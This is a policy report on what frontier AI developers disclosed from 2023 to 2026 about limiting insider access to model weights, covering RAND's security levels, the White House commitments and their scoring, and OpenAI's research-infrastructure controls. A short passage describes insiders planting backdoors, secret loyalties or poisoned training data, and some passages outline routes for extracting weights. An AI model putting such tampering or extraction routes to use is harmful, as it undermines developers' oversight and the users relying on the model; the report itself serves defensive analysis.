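# What Frontier AI Developers Have Disclosed About Insider Access, 2023 to 2026

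## Insider access and the ways a developer can limit it

Insider access is the authorized access that a company's employees, contractors and executives have to its systems and premises. At a company that builds large AI models, those systems can include the model itself. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers have published commitments, policies and risk reports that touch on how they limit this access. Some of these documents describe specific controls, while in others the developers promise to add controls later or urge the rest of the industry to adopt them.

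A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Developers usually keep them on their own servers and let customers send text in and receive text back, so they can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. They have none of these controls over a stolen copy. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief would pay only the running cost. The thief would also need the architecture, the layout of the network, but RAND thought it might be possible to work this out from the weights. Nothing would then prevent the thief from retraining the copy until it stopped refusing requests.

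Insiders also get the newest models first. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), staff at Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Use of a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment, whether or not the company later releases the model.

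### Three kinds of harm

The most familiar insider harm is theft of model weights. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. In the closest criminal case, a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists hardware designs and training software as examples of the stolen material, but not weights. It also describes North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get IT jobs at US companies, so an insider may be hostile from the first day of work.

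An insider might instead alter the model without taking it. Delaney and colleagues mention poisoning the training data and tampering with the code or automated graders used in training. Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers commonly place before each conversation, is quicker and changes the model's behaviour for every user at once without altering the weights. Banerjee, who wrote a report on such attacks for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, distinguishes among a general political slant, a backdoor (bad behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) and a secret loyalty (the model covertly serves someone's interests). There is little public evidence of insiders doing any of this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code, but the account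 comes from a Chinese news outlet by way of Reuters, and the report says that little information is available.

The remaining harm is misuse, which an insider can commit without copying or changing a model. Developers keep less restricted models, which lack the refusals or filters that customers encounter, for legitimate uses. Anthropic, for example, used such a version of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much it could help people with virology work. An insider with the same access could use it for a purpose the company has not approved, such as planning a cyberattack or developing a pathogen.

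A control on one of these harms may do nothing to prevent the others. Information security has separate terms for the first two problems. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. Integrity, as IAPS's *AI Integrity* applies the word to AI, means that a system is free of secret or unauthorised changes. A company could make its weights nearly impossible to steal and still let any researcher add a file to the training data. Strict review of every change to that data wouldn't stop an employee from asking a dangerous question of a model that will answer it. Monitoring those questions won't catch someone who copies the weights straight from storage.

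RAND's report covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It does not cover integrity or the misuse of legitimate interfaces, though some of its measures help more widely, such as routinely comparing running software with a trusted reference copy. A developer that meets one of RAND's levels has therefore shown something about its protection against theft, but little about how it protects integrity or prevents misuse.

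### One request, step by step

An engineer who has to find out why a new model gives garbled answers in one language may need to run test code against the weights.

Under the rule of least privilege, each person gets only the access the job requires, for only as long as the job requires it. An engineer starts with no access, and if she needs to test one model, she gets permission to run tests on it but not to change it. A permission far broader than her task would give a dishonest engineer, or someone who had stolen her password, access to everything at once. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, recommends small interfaces that each do one thing over open-ended sessions in which a user can type any command. But even a small interface can expose a model's weights. RAND pointed out that if a function returns a single weight on request, someone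 can copy all of them by running it enough times.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a 2023 post, describes a design in which nobody has standing access to critical systems and everybody must ask a coworker for access for a limited period, with a business reason. If a permission expires at the end of the day, it can't be forgotten when an employee changes teams or finishes a project, then used by someone who steals the account a year later. The time limit doesn't restrict what the employee does while the permission lasts.

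Multi-party approval requires a colleague to agree to a request before it goes ahead, so a dishonest engineer has to recruit or deceive someone else. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at the desk, and they regard the system as of little value unless the second person can say no. They suggest that approvers be able to refer a request to a security team afterwards, or that independent auditors check a share of approvals. Approvers also need to see exactly what they are agreeing to, which is easier for "run this test" than for "join the group with access to production". Google Cloud offers its customers two levels of approval in case an attacker has taken over the first approver's account.

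Approval also needs to be hard to get around. RAND singled out features that let a programmer force a change through, and ways to reach the files directly instead of through the usual tools. Most large systems have at least one deliberate bypass, because someone must be able to repair the authorisation system if it breaks down. Barrett and colleagues call this "breakglass" access, after the fire alarm. They recommend limiting it to a small team and monitoring every use.

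While the engineer works, the system logs what she does, which helps others notice harm and trace it to a person. RAND asked for logs that the system can add to but no one can edit. Logs also need detail to be useful, since a note that she opened an unrestricted session reveals almost nothing about what she did in it. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record such sessions. Somebody also has to read the logs. At Google, emergency access is typically reviewed by teammates, who know what normal work looks like and can spot a colleague repeatedly opening something unusual, while a central team searches for break-ins that span several groups.

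The last step is egress control, which limits where a researcher's results can go when they leave the protected environment, or how fast. It guards against an insider who has passed every earlier step honestly, or seemed to, and then tries to take the weights. In one arrangement that RAND suggested, approved researchers may run any code they like on a closed server, but each can take out only a gigabyte of output a month, and only a fixed number of accounts, say 50, have a quota at all. Some models already exceeded a terabyte in 2024, and one researcher would need about 83 years to take out that much. RAND recommended treating a model's effective size as a tenth of its real size or less, because compressed copies work nearly as well and part of a model may be dangerous enough. At a tenth, one researcher would need about eight years, but 50 account holders acting together would need two months,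 so the number of accounts matters as much as the monthly limit.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with ordinary work, while others thought them ineffective and badly disruptive. Rate limits do very little to prevent misuse, since a gigabyte holds several hundred thousand pages of text, far more than someone who only wants the model's answers would need.

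### RAND's security levels

RAND also proposed a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for rating how capable an attacker a developer can withstand. Each level matches a class of attacker, OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. The table condenses the definitions reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough upper scale of one operation |
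|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have much less money and skill but already have access |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million, help from a state |
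| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of these | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades |

RAND first includes insiders at OC3. SL2 does not cover them, although RAND noted that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates in OC3 because robust defences against the two require similar investment, but the measures only partly overlap. A developer that reports protection against criminal hackers has therefore not disclosed whether it is protected against its own staff.

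The class is also a poor fit for an employee who works for a foreign state. RAND's list of ways to gain access to model weights includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate, and an intelligence service that uses these methods has the resources of an OC4 or OC5 attacker.

RAND based the levels largely on interviews with about 30 experts, who mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. RAND did not present the levels as a compliance standard, and it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

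### Four kinds of public statement

What a company publishes about such controls can mean quite different things. An invented developer, Larkfield, might write any of these sentences:

- A control in place: "Nobody at Larkfield can copy model weights without a second person's approval."
- A plan: "We intend to extend this approval to our contractors."
- A target with a date: "By 31 March 2027, every permission to reach the weights will expire within eight hours."
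- A recommendation to the industry: "AI companies should require two people to approve access to weights."

Only the first statement describes protection that exists when Larkfield publishes it, and readers have to take the company's word for it unless someone outside has checked. After March 2027, they can check whether Larkfield met the target. The plan has no date, so Larkfield can hardly be shown to have missed it, and the recommendation doesn't bind anyone, including Larkfield.

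A single document can mix recommendations, descriptions of industry practice and claims about a developer's own controls. In a 2023 post, Anthropic recommended two-party control, another name for multi-party approval, for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. It said that large technology companies already used the method widely and that Anthropic "is implementing" such controls. This wording supports only the claim that work was under way in 2023, not that the controls were in place. By May 2025, Anthropic was listing two-party authorisation for access to weights among its controls.

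What a control protects also matters. According to Google Cloud, Google's staff have no access to systems by default and cannot reach customer data unless another person approves. This control is in place and fairly strict, but it applies to customer data and does not determine who can copy the weights of Google's own models.

### What security teams hold back

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. RAND accepted that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share. Delaney and colleagues would put reporting on insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use the access criteria, monitoring methods and vetting procedures as a guide. Barrett and colleagues note that a central audit team may set tripwires, extra alerts that few people in the company know about, which would stop working if many people knew how they worked.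 They add that if error messages explain each refusal in full, an attacker can work out the policy and write a request that passes.

This reasoning applies to fewer details than it might seem to. Any employee who asks for access to weights immediately learns that a second person has to agree, so a malicious insider would learn almost nothing from seeing the rule published. Publishing it may do some good, since Barrett and colleagues describe the rule as partly meant to discourage people who fear discipline or detection. A developer could also disclose which of the three harms a control addresses, whether it applies to contractors and executives, whether an emergency bypass exists and when an outsider last tested the arrangement. Disclosing the threshold that sets off an alert, or a list of systems with patchy logs, could help a malicious insider. The case for withholding the number of people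 with access is less clear. Delaney and colleagues assign it to the confidential annex, though a rounded public figure seems unlikely to help a thief much.

Secrecy has risks too. RAND worried that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences well beyond the company, with no outsider able to question it. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to explain what their risk reports omit, because otherwise nobody can tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. A developer could partly meet that request by saying that it is withholding a figure for security reasons, which would not help an attacker.

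## The White House commitments of 2023 and how they were scored

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight voluntary commitments on AI, one of which concerned access to model weights. Two years later, researchers looked for public evidence that these companies and nine later signatories had kept their commitments. They found the least evidence for the commitment on the security of weights.

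### What the companies promised

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to store and work with them in an appropriately secure environment. They also made two promises specifically about insiders, which were to limit access to weights "to those whose job function requires it" and to establish a robust programme for detecting insider threats.

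The promise on access amounts to least privilege without the time limit, so an employee whose job requires the weights could keep access to them for years. The companies did not promise that a second person would approve access, and they did not specify who decides which jobs require access or whether executives have to pass the same test. Under the promise on detection, the programme has to be consistent with the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. A company that protects those secrets badly could protect its weights just as badly and still meet the commitment.

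The commitment is mainly about theft and leaks. The stated purpose of the secure environment is to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", but an employee who poisons training data or misuses a less restricted model doesn't release anything. A good detection programme might catch such an employee, but the companies did not promise to design one for that purpose.

The commitment was also narrow in scope, applying only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the day, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a strict reading, a company could sign in July 2023 and change nothing about how it protected the weights of its existing models. Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For this round, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which made more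 sense for companies well behind the frontier. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

These promises describe planned controls rather than existing ones. The White House said the companies were making the commitments immediately, but it set no deadline for restricting access or having a detection programme running, and it did not set up a way to check compliance. An Associated Press story, which PBS carried as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

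### What the UK and Seoul summits added

The first chance to see the details behind the promise came that autumn, when the UK government asked leading companies to outline their policies in nine areas before its AI Safety Summit. One area was security controls, "including securing model weights". The seven companies that answered were the ones that had signed in July. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to their answers, which came out on 27 October.

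Their answers on insiders differed considerably. Microsoft described identity and access controls on its AI technology, and said it logged access requests to identify anomalies and unauthorised access. Meta wrote that it intended to implement insider-threat detection, but gave no evidence that it had done so. Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, said that it restricted access to data and code, but did not say that it restricted access to model weights. All three had agreed to the same text three months earlier, but there was no standard format for such an answer, and the UK Government said at the time that nobody had yet established best practices for the safety of frontier AI.

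At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to further voluntary commitments. Nine had not been among the original seven, including xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which the policy database AGORA reproduces, the companies pledged to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model ...". This repeats the heading of the White House commitment almost word for word but omits the two specific promises beneath it, on job function and on detection. xAI and Zhipu.ai, which never signed the White House text, therefore made a vaguer pledge than Microsoft or Meta had already made.

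The Seoul commitments added a duty to publish safety frameworks setting out how companies test models for severe risks and how they address those risks, including through information security. The companies also committed to accountable governance and public transparency about their approach. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, four more companies joined later, and twelve companies had published such a policy by August 2025. Outsiders can at least hold a company to its published framework. The White House commitments had required public reports on what models can do and how they were tested, but not on how companies protected model weights.

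### How the researchers scored sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. They scored each company using only documents it had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and zero otherwise.

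Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole group then settled the rest by discussion. Random scoring would produce agreement about half the time, so the scores involve a fair amount of judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The six highest scorers were the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Each earned two points for being a member, which accounts for a little of their lead.

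Weight security scored lowest of the eight commitments, but the paper gives two averages for it. In the abstract, Wang and colleagues report 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. In the results section of the published version, they report 22.9%. The averages differ because the detailed scores give Palantir, a data-analysis company, all three points for weight security by default, since Wang and colleagues judged that it did not develop frontier models. Those points raise the average to 22.9% and leave 10 companies at zero. Scoring Palantir at zero produces the abstract's figures. It is probably most informative to exclude Palantir, since it had no frontier weights to protect. The other 15 companies earned 8 of a possible 45 points, or about 18%, and 10 of them earned none.

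The table shows the scores of the five companies that earned those 8 points, along with Meta's. "Yes" means the researchers found enough public evidence.

| Company | Model scored | Secure environment for weights | Insider-threat detection | Weight access limited by job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | o1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Yes | No | Yes |
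| Amazon | Nova | Yes | No | No |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic got the point for insider-threat detection, because it mentioned an insider-risk programme in its safety framework.

### How OpenAI got two points out of three

To get the point for a secure environment, a company had to describe controls that specifically protect weights; general good practice in cloud security did not count. OpenAI got the point because it had written in 2024 about research environments it built for model security, including the protection of weights.

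The indicator on access required a company to restrict weights to authorised staff who need them for their role. Here too, evidence of limits on data or code was not enough. OpenAI earned the second point because it had described an internal service called AccessManager that handles authorisation for sensitive resources, including weights.

To earn the third point, a company needed an insider-threat detection programme that covered its models or AI services. The researchers recorded "No evidence found", which left OpenAI with 66.7%. Beside this they cite a 2024 article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Under their rules a press report could not earn a point, and a company that is hiring an investigator may not yet have a working programme. But the headline suggests that OpenAI was doing something about insider risk, which the zero alone does not show.

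Each of the three indicators is worth a third of a company's score, and the researchers do not seem to have applied the criteria evenly. Anthropic got its point for a secure environment partly because it said in 2023 that it "is implementing" two-party controls. Meta got nothing for saying that it intended to implement insider-threat detection, which is only a slightly weaker statement. The scoring on access is harder to defend. Cohere had said that only employees who need access for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, but Wang and colleagues refused the point because infrastructure is not the same as weights. Google got the point for controls that give access only to necessary personnel for business purposes, although the explanation of its score does not mention weights either. Google would have scored zero on the whole commitment if they had treated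 it as they treated Cohere.

### What a zero can show

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company may have no such control, may have one it has not disclosed, or may have published something too general to count.

According to the explanations that accompany the scores, the researchers found nothing relevant on weight security for Adobe, Scale AI and Stability AI. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce also scored zero, but all three sell products or services that help to detect insider threats, so their zeros are better evidence that they had not disclosed a programme than that they lacked one. It would be odd if IBM, for example, had no such programme of its own, but it had not said that one covered the people who train its Granite models.

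Some zeros also reflect a poor fit between the commitment and the company. The commitment covers unreleased weights, but the researchers scored Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone could already download. IBM and Nvidia had also published theirs. Restricting which employees could access those weights would have been pointless by then. All three companies had weights to protect before each release, but a score based on a model that is already public is weak evidence of how well they protected them. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for giving the same commitments to companies with very different businesses, and mention weight security as an example. They addressed this by giving Palantir full marks, but made no similar allowance for companies that publish their weights.

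The paper that scored the companies acknowledges that they promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, so a company could keep its other promises without leaving any public trace. It also accepts that security concerns may lead companies to withhold details of how they protect weights and detect insider threats, and that complete openness could weaken that protection. It defends the method on the grounds that the commitments were public and high-profile, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

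Their better argument is that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security. If Anthropic can say that it has an insider-risk programme without obviously weakening its security, Google and Amazon presumably can too. This is persuasive because a company can meet the indicators by disclosing that a control exists, without explaining how it works, so secrecy is a weak excuse for a zero. But the argument shows only that the companies that scored zero could have disclosed more, not whether they had the controls.

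Wang and colleagues relied on what companies wrote about themselves, so Microsoft's two points show that it described certain controls, not that anyone outside the company had tested them. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company might have restricted access to its weights long before July 2023 for ordinary commercial reasons. The researchers recommend that future signatories report which of their actions were new.

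By 2026 the scores were also out of date. Anthropic's May 2025 list of controls, for example, was published too late to be included. The scores are most useful as a record of how little most signatories had said about their own insiders in the first year and a half.

### Whether the commitments still apply in 2026

The commitments were not legally binding, and the White House set no penalty for breaking them. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments. Neither the government nor the signatories appear to have formally ended them since.

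The commitments may have lapsed under their own terms. Under the White House text, the companies intend them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. California and the European Union now have binding rules that touch on the security of weights, but the text doesn't specify whose regulations would count or how much they would have to overlap with the commitments. In 2026 a signatory could reasonably argue that the promise to limit access to weights by job function and detect insider threats still stands, or that the law has replaced it, and nobody has the task of deciding which is right.

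## OpenAI's 2024 account of who can reach its model weights

On 5 June 2024, OpenAI published *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), a short description of how it secured the supercomputers on which it trained its models. Wang and colleagues based both of OpenAI's points for weight security on this document. It also explains how an employee gets access to weights, which a yes-or-no score can't convey. OpenAI (2025) still referred to it in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, written for the AI summit in Paris.

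OpenAI wanted to protect unreleased weights above almost anything else on its research systems, while giving researchers enough access to work efficiently. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains why this is difficult. Weights are useful mainly while they are online, on machines that serve customers or run research. Anyone who takes over those machines, or logs in as someone with access to them, may be able to copy the files. By contrast, the owner of a root certificate, which is used to verify the identity of other computers, can keep its secret key offline permanently or split it so that several people are needed to use it.

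### From login to expiry

OpenAI kept the weights of unreleased models, which researchers may need for experiments, in storage accounts on Azure, the Microsoft cloud service where it built its research systems.

OpenAI employees log in through Entra ID, Microsoft's service for checking users' identities. It can require further verification when a new session looks risky, and it flags unusual logins, supplementing OpenAI's own detection tools. These checks mainly protect against outsiders who have stolen a password. An employee who intends to steal the weights can log in to her own account from her usual computer, and the login will look normal.

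She then opens AccessManager, a service OpenAI built to handle permission requests, and searches for the storage account. GPT-4 suggests roles (bundles of permissions) that would give her access. A large company may have many roles, so someone in a hurry is likely to ask for a broad one that she knows will work. OpenAI added the suggestions to steer people towards narrower roles.

GPT-4 can suggest the wrong role, and OpenAI relied on people to catch this, both when the researcher makes her request and when others approve it. But the first check may be made by the researcher herself, who has little reason to object to a role that is too broad. OpenAI gave no figures showing how often the suggestions were wrong or whether staff ended up with less access than before.

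AccessManager passes her request to the approvers specified by a written policy for the resource. OpenAI spread these decisions among different approvers instead of centralizing them. An approver who knows the project can tell whether she needs the weights. But that approver may also be her friend or report to her, in which case Barrett and colleagues' warning about people who feel unable to refuse would apply.

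OpenAI required multi-party approval for access to storage that contains weights. It didn't say how many people had to approve or whether the researcher requesting access counted as one of the parties.

Once the approvers agree, the requester has access for a set period, and it lapses unless she renews it. OpenAI did not disclose how long the period is or whether a renewal needs the same approvals as the original request. If she could renew a three-month permission with one click, her access would be close to permanent.

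The approvals determine whether a researcher gets access. OpenAI did not describe any further approval when she opens or copies a file. A dishonest researcher would therefore have to deceive her colleagues only once, and could then act alone until the permission expired. An honest researcher who later decided to misuse her access, or a hacker who had taken over her account, could do the same. This is weaker than requiring a second person to approve each copy of the weights, although that rule would be hard to follow in a laboratory where people load models all day.

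### What stops the weights from leaving

OpenAI also limited where a researcher with permission to read the weights could send them. Its egress control was "deny-by-default", meaning that programs in the research environment could send data only to internet destinations on an approved list. For example, uploading the weights to a personal file-sharing account would fail unless that service was on the list. OpenAI kept the list short by connecting to other services over private links where the provider offered them.

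The list limits where data can go, but OpenAI did not mention any limit on how much can go, such as the quotas RAND proposed. A volume limit would matter if an approved destination accepts large files. A code-hosting site, for example, might be on the list for good reasons and also let anyone open an account. OpenAI had good reason not to publish the list, since it would show a thief which destinations to try, but it could have disclosed whether it also limited volume. It also didn't explain whether a researcher who connects from her laptop can save files to the laptop. If she can, the weights could leave without passing through the research environment's internet connection.

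OpenAI also restricted the programs that researchers run. It managed these programs with Kubernetes, software that distributes them across many machines. Each program got only the permissions its role allowed, and an automatic check before it started limited its privileges and network access. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI added gVisor, which puts another barrier between a program and the machine it runs on. Without such barriers, a researcher not permitted to read a model's weights might write a program that escapes its isolation and reads them from a machine it shares with someone else's work.

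Programs have their own passwords and keys, and an insider who obtained one might reach the weights without making a request in AccessManager. OpenAI kept these credentials in a separate key-management service and limited which users and programs could retrieve or change them.

### Changing the controls and testing them

An insider could also try to weaken the controls themselves. Much of OpenAI's infrastructure was configured through code, so changing one line might add a new destination to the approved list. OpenAI required multi-party approval to merge code into its deployment branch. Automated systems also enforced the expected configuration, usually several times a day, which should have quickly undone any change made by hand. These systems also had access to secrets, so OpenAI restricted who could create or start them.

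This rule is the part of the account that comes closest to protecting integrity, because it would make it harder for one engineer to tamper with the machines on which OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI did not explicitly extend the rule to training data, to the graders that score a model's answers in training, or to system prompts, so the account is little help in judging whether one employee could have given a model a hidden bias.

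OpenAI also hired what it called a leading security consultancy to try to break into the research environment, and it used internal and external red teams, which imitate attackers. It did not name the consultancy, date the test or report what the testers found. It did not say whether the testers started with an employee's account, which matters because a test that starts outside the company may reveal little about what a researcher with valid access could do.

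In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on weights, called red-teaming one of the best measures available because nobody has a good way to prove from first principles that a system is secure. But he warned that it easily creates false confidence. Testers need enough skill, time and money to imitate the attacker the company is worried about, and half an hour of attempted hacking can't show how a system would hold up against a state over five years. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's description whether its tests were closer to a brief attempt or a sustained attack by a state.

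As of June 2024, no outside standard covered the research environment. OpenAI wrote that it was "exploring" compliance regimes and evaluating existing standards, along with custom controls for AI, but this plan had no date.

### How firm the wording is

OpenAI's summary of its protections for weights lists multi-party approval, private links to storage, egress control and detection, but introduces them with "these measures may include", which does not by itself commit OpenAI to any of them. Elsewhere in the same account, OpenAI stated without qualification that access to storage containing weights requires multi-party approval and that it had adopted the deny-by-default policy, so it is fair to count both as controls OpenAI claimed to have in place. Its claim about private links is a little weaker, because it wrote that it used them extensively "where offered".

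AccessManager's policies can be "stringent or flexible", depending on the resource. This is sensible, because a request to see a test dashboard shouldn't need the same scrutiny as a request for weights. OpenAI says that access to weights in research storage requires multi-party approval, but not how senior or independent the approvers must be, or how soon access must expire. A policy could let two of the requester's immediate colleagues approve a year of access and still be consistent with everything OpenAI wrote.

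OpenAI also said that research sometimes needs exceptions, with "appropriate compensating controls", meaning substitute safeguards. For example, if an experiment can't run under the normal network limits, the security team might lift a limit for that experiment and watch its traffic more closely. An account that claimed no exceptions would be harder to believe, because research needs change quickly. But OpenAI did not state any limits on these exceptions, which might apply only to network settings or might let some people skip approval for access to weights.

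OpenAI wrote that it maintains "a mosaic of detective controls" and that it intentionally withheld the details. This partly meets the request by Delaney and colleagues that developers make clear when an omission is deliberate. But OpenAI withheld more than it needed to, because it could have said whether the controls look for suspicious behaviour by employees with valid access, as opposed to hackers, without revealing how they work. It did describe flagging unusual logins, but that is different from looking for suspicious behaviour by employees with valid access.

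### What OpenAI left out

The most obvious omission from OpenAI's account is the number of people who could access the weights. In August 2024, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access even at the labs he thought were taking security most seriously. He did not name any company, so the figure can't be attributed to OpenAI.

He also gave a simple calculation to show why the number matters. If a chief executive is 98% sure that each of 50 employees would never leak the weights, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With 300 employees and 99.9% confidence in each, it is still about 26%. Nevo called his estimate simplistic. It treats each employee's honesty as independent of everyone else's, and it assumes that anyone who tries to leak the weights will succeed, which egress control and logs are meant to prevent. The calculation still shows how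 quickly small doubts add up, and why it helps to have an expiry date, which reduces the number of people with access on any given day.

Nevo accepted that labs need hundreds of people to work with weights in some way, including those who build the models and those who study how they work internally. He proposed giving most of them narrower access. Customers already use the weights only through an interface that returns answers, and staff could have perhaps 50 more interfaces, each designed and tested to prevent anyone from extracting the weights. The few who need to read all the weights freely could do so in a secured room and leave the data there. RAND likewise judged that most uses of weights don't require free access to all of them.

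A useful disclosure would give the number of people who can read the weight files and the number who can only run the model. OpenAI's 2024 account gives neither number. It covers access to the storage that holds the files and does not describe any interface that would let a researcher work with the weights without being able to copy them.

OpenAI described the approvers only as authorised personnel with appropriate oversight, so they might be managers, security staff or other members of the researcher's team. It did not disclose whether founders and executives must make the same requests as everyone else.

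Anyone who can change AccessManager's policies could appoint a friend as approver for one storage account, or remove the need for approval altogether. If OpenAI kept the policies as code, as it did its infrastructure, changing them would also need multi-party approval, but OpenAI did not say whether it did. A few administrators may also be able to bypass AccessManager entirely. The storage accounts rely on Azure to check permissions, and someone with enough control over OpenAI's Azure settings might be able to grant access there directly. RAND warned about such bypasses, so it would help to know how many of these administrators there are and who monitors them.

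OpenAI did not disclose how many exceptions it made, either. Two a year, each approved by the head of security, would hardly weaken the controls, but if there were two a day, the written rules would be a poor guide to what researchers could actually do.

The account also covers only research systems. In its May post, OpenAI said that weights must also be on the machines that serve ChatGPT and the company's other products. Engineers who keep those products running might have access to the copies on those machines, and OpenAI did not say in June whether they needed the same approvals.

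Finally, OpenAI described control over the files and almost nothing about control over use of the model. An employee who only puts questions to an unreleased model might never have to go through AccessManager. (OpenAI's later and undated *Frontier Governance Framework* does mention rate limits and monitoring for interface access.)

Using the model may also help someone steal it. An attacker can try to reconstruct a model from a very large number of its answers, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that someone inside the company's network could ask more questions, faster and perhaps with less monitoring than a customer. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed completely about whether this could work. Some thought it would be trivial, while others thought it mathematically impossible because the answers contain far less information than the weights. Nevo found the argument that it was impossible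 the strongest, but he wasn't confident in it, since a thief might be satisfied with a smaller copy that does one dangerous thing well.

### The six proposals of May 2024

OpenAI's May post is easy to confuse with its June account because both concern the protection of weights and appeared about a month apart. The May post is mostly about controls that did not yet exist in a usable form. In it, OpenAI presented six security measures as investments for "future capabilities" and wrote that achieving them would take research, investment and commitment, although The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reported that OpenAI "has introduced" them.

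| Measure | What OpenAI had in mind | Status in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI chips | Weights stay encrypted until they reach an authorised chip | Proposal; early products were just reaching the market |
| Network and tenant isolation | Sensitive systems can run offline, and the cloud provider's staff and other customers cannot reach the weights | Proposal; OpenAI called isolation a priority but described no finished system |
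| Data-centre security | Two-person rules, bans on carrying storage devices in or out, remote "kill switches" | Proposal; some methods were conventional, but OpenAI did not claim to use them |
| Audits designed for AI | New standards alongside existing security standards | Proposal; OpenAI was helping to lead an industry group on AI security |
| AI for cyber defence | Models help security teams analyse data and respond to attacks | Partly in use |
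| Resilience, redundancy and research | Overlapping controls, and research into how to defeat them | Mostly a call for further work |

Trusted computing would change the researcher's position most. Nevo explained to Rodriguez and Harris that a protected part of the hardware holds the only key that can decrypt the weights and runs only code that an authorised person has signed. That code can use the weights to answer a question but can't output them. If the researcher copied the files from storage, she would have an encrypted copy that she couldn't decrypt.

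Almost everyone Nevo's team interviewed was enthusiastic about this method, but Nevo listed several weaknesses. A company would still have to trust whoever sets up the system and signs the code, so some of the power to steal weights would pass from researchers to those people. The only graphics processor (GPU) that supported the method at the time, Nvidia's H100, was not designed to resist physical attacks. Encryption also does not prevent anyone from misusing a model through the interface that answers questions. OpenAI also cautioned that success was "far from given".

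In May, OpenAI wrote in its measures for networks and data centres that weights must not be accessible to unauthorised cloud engineers or data-centre technicians, or to attackers who bribe them or use their credentials. OpenAI stated this as a requirement and did not claim to have met it. These engineers and technicians count as insiders in this report, although many of them work for another company. OpenAI ran its research on Azure, so they would have included Microsoft's staff. The June account describes how OpenAI's own researchers get permission but does not explain what kept Microsoft's engineers out.

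OpenAI also wrote in May that the most sensitive work might run entirely offline. The research environment it described in June was less restrictive, with connections to approved internet destinations. OpenAI acknowledged that working offline would not suit every task.

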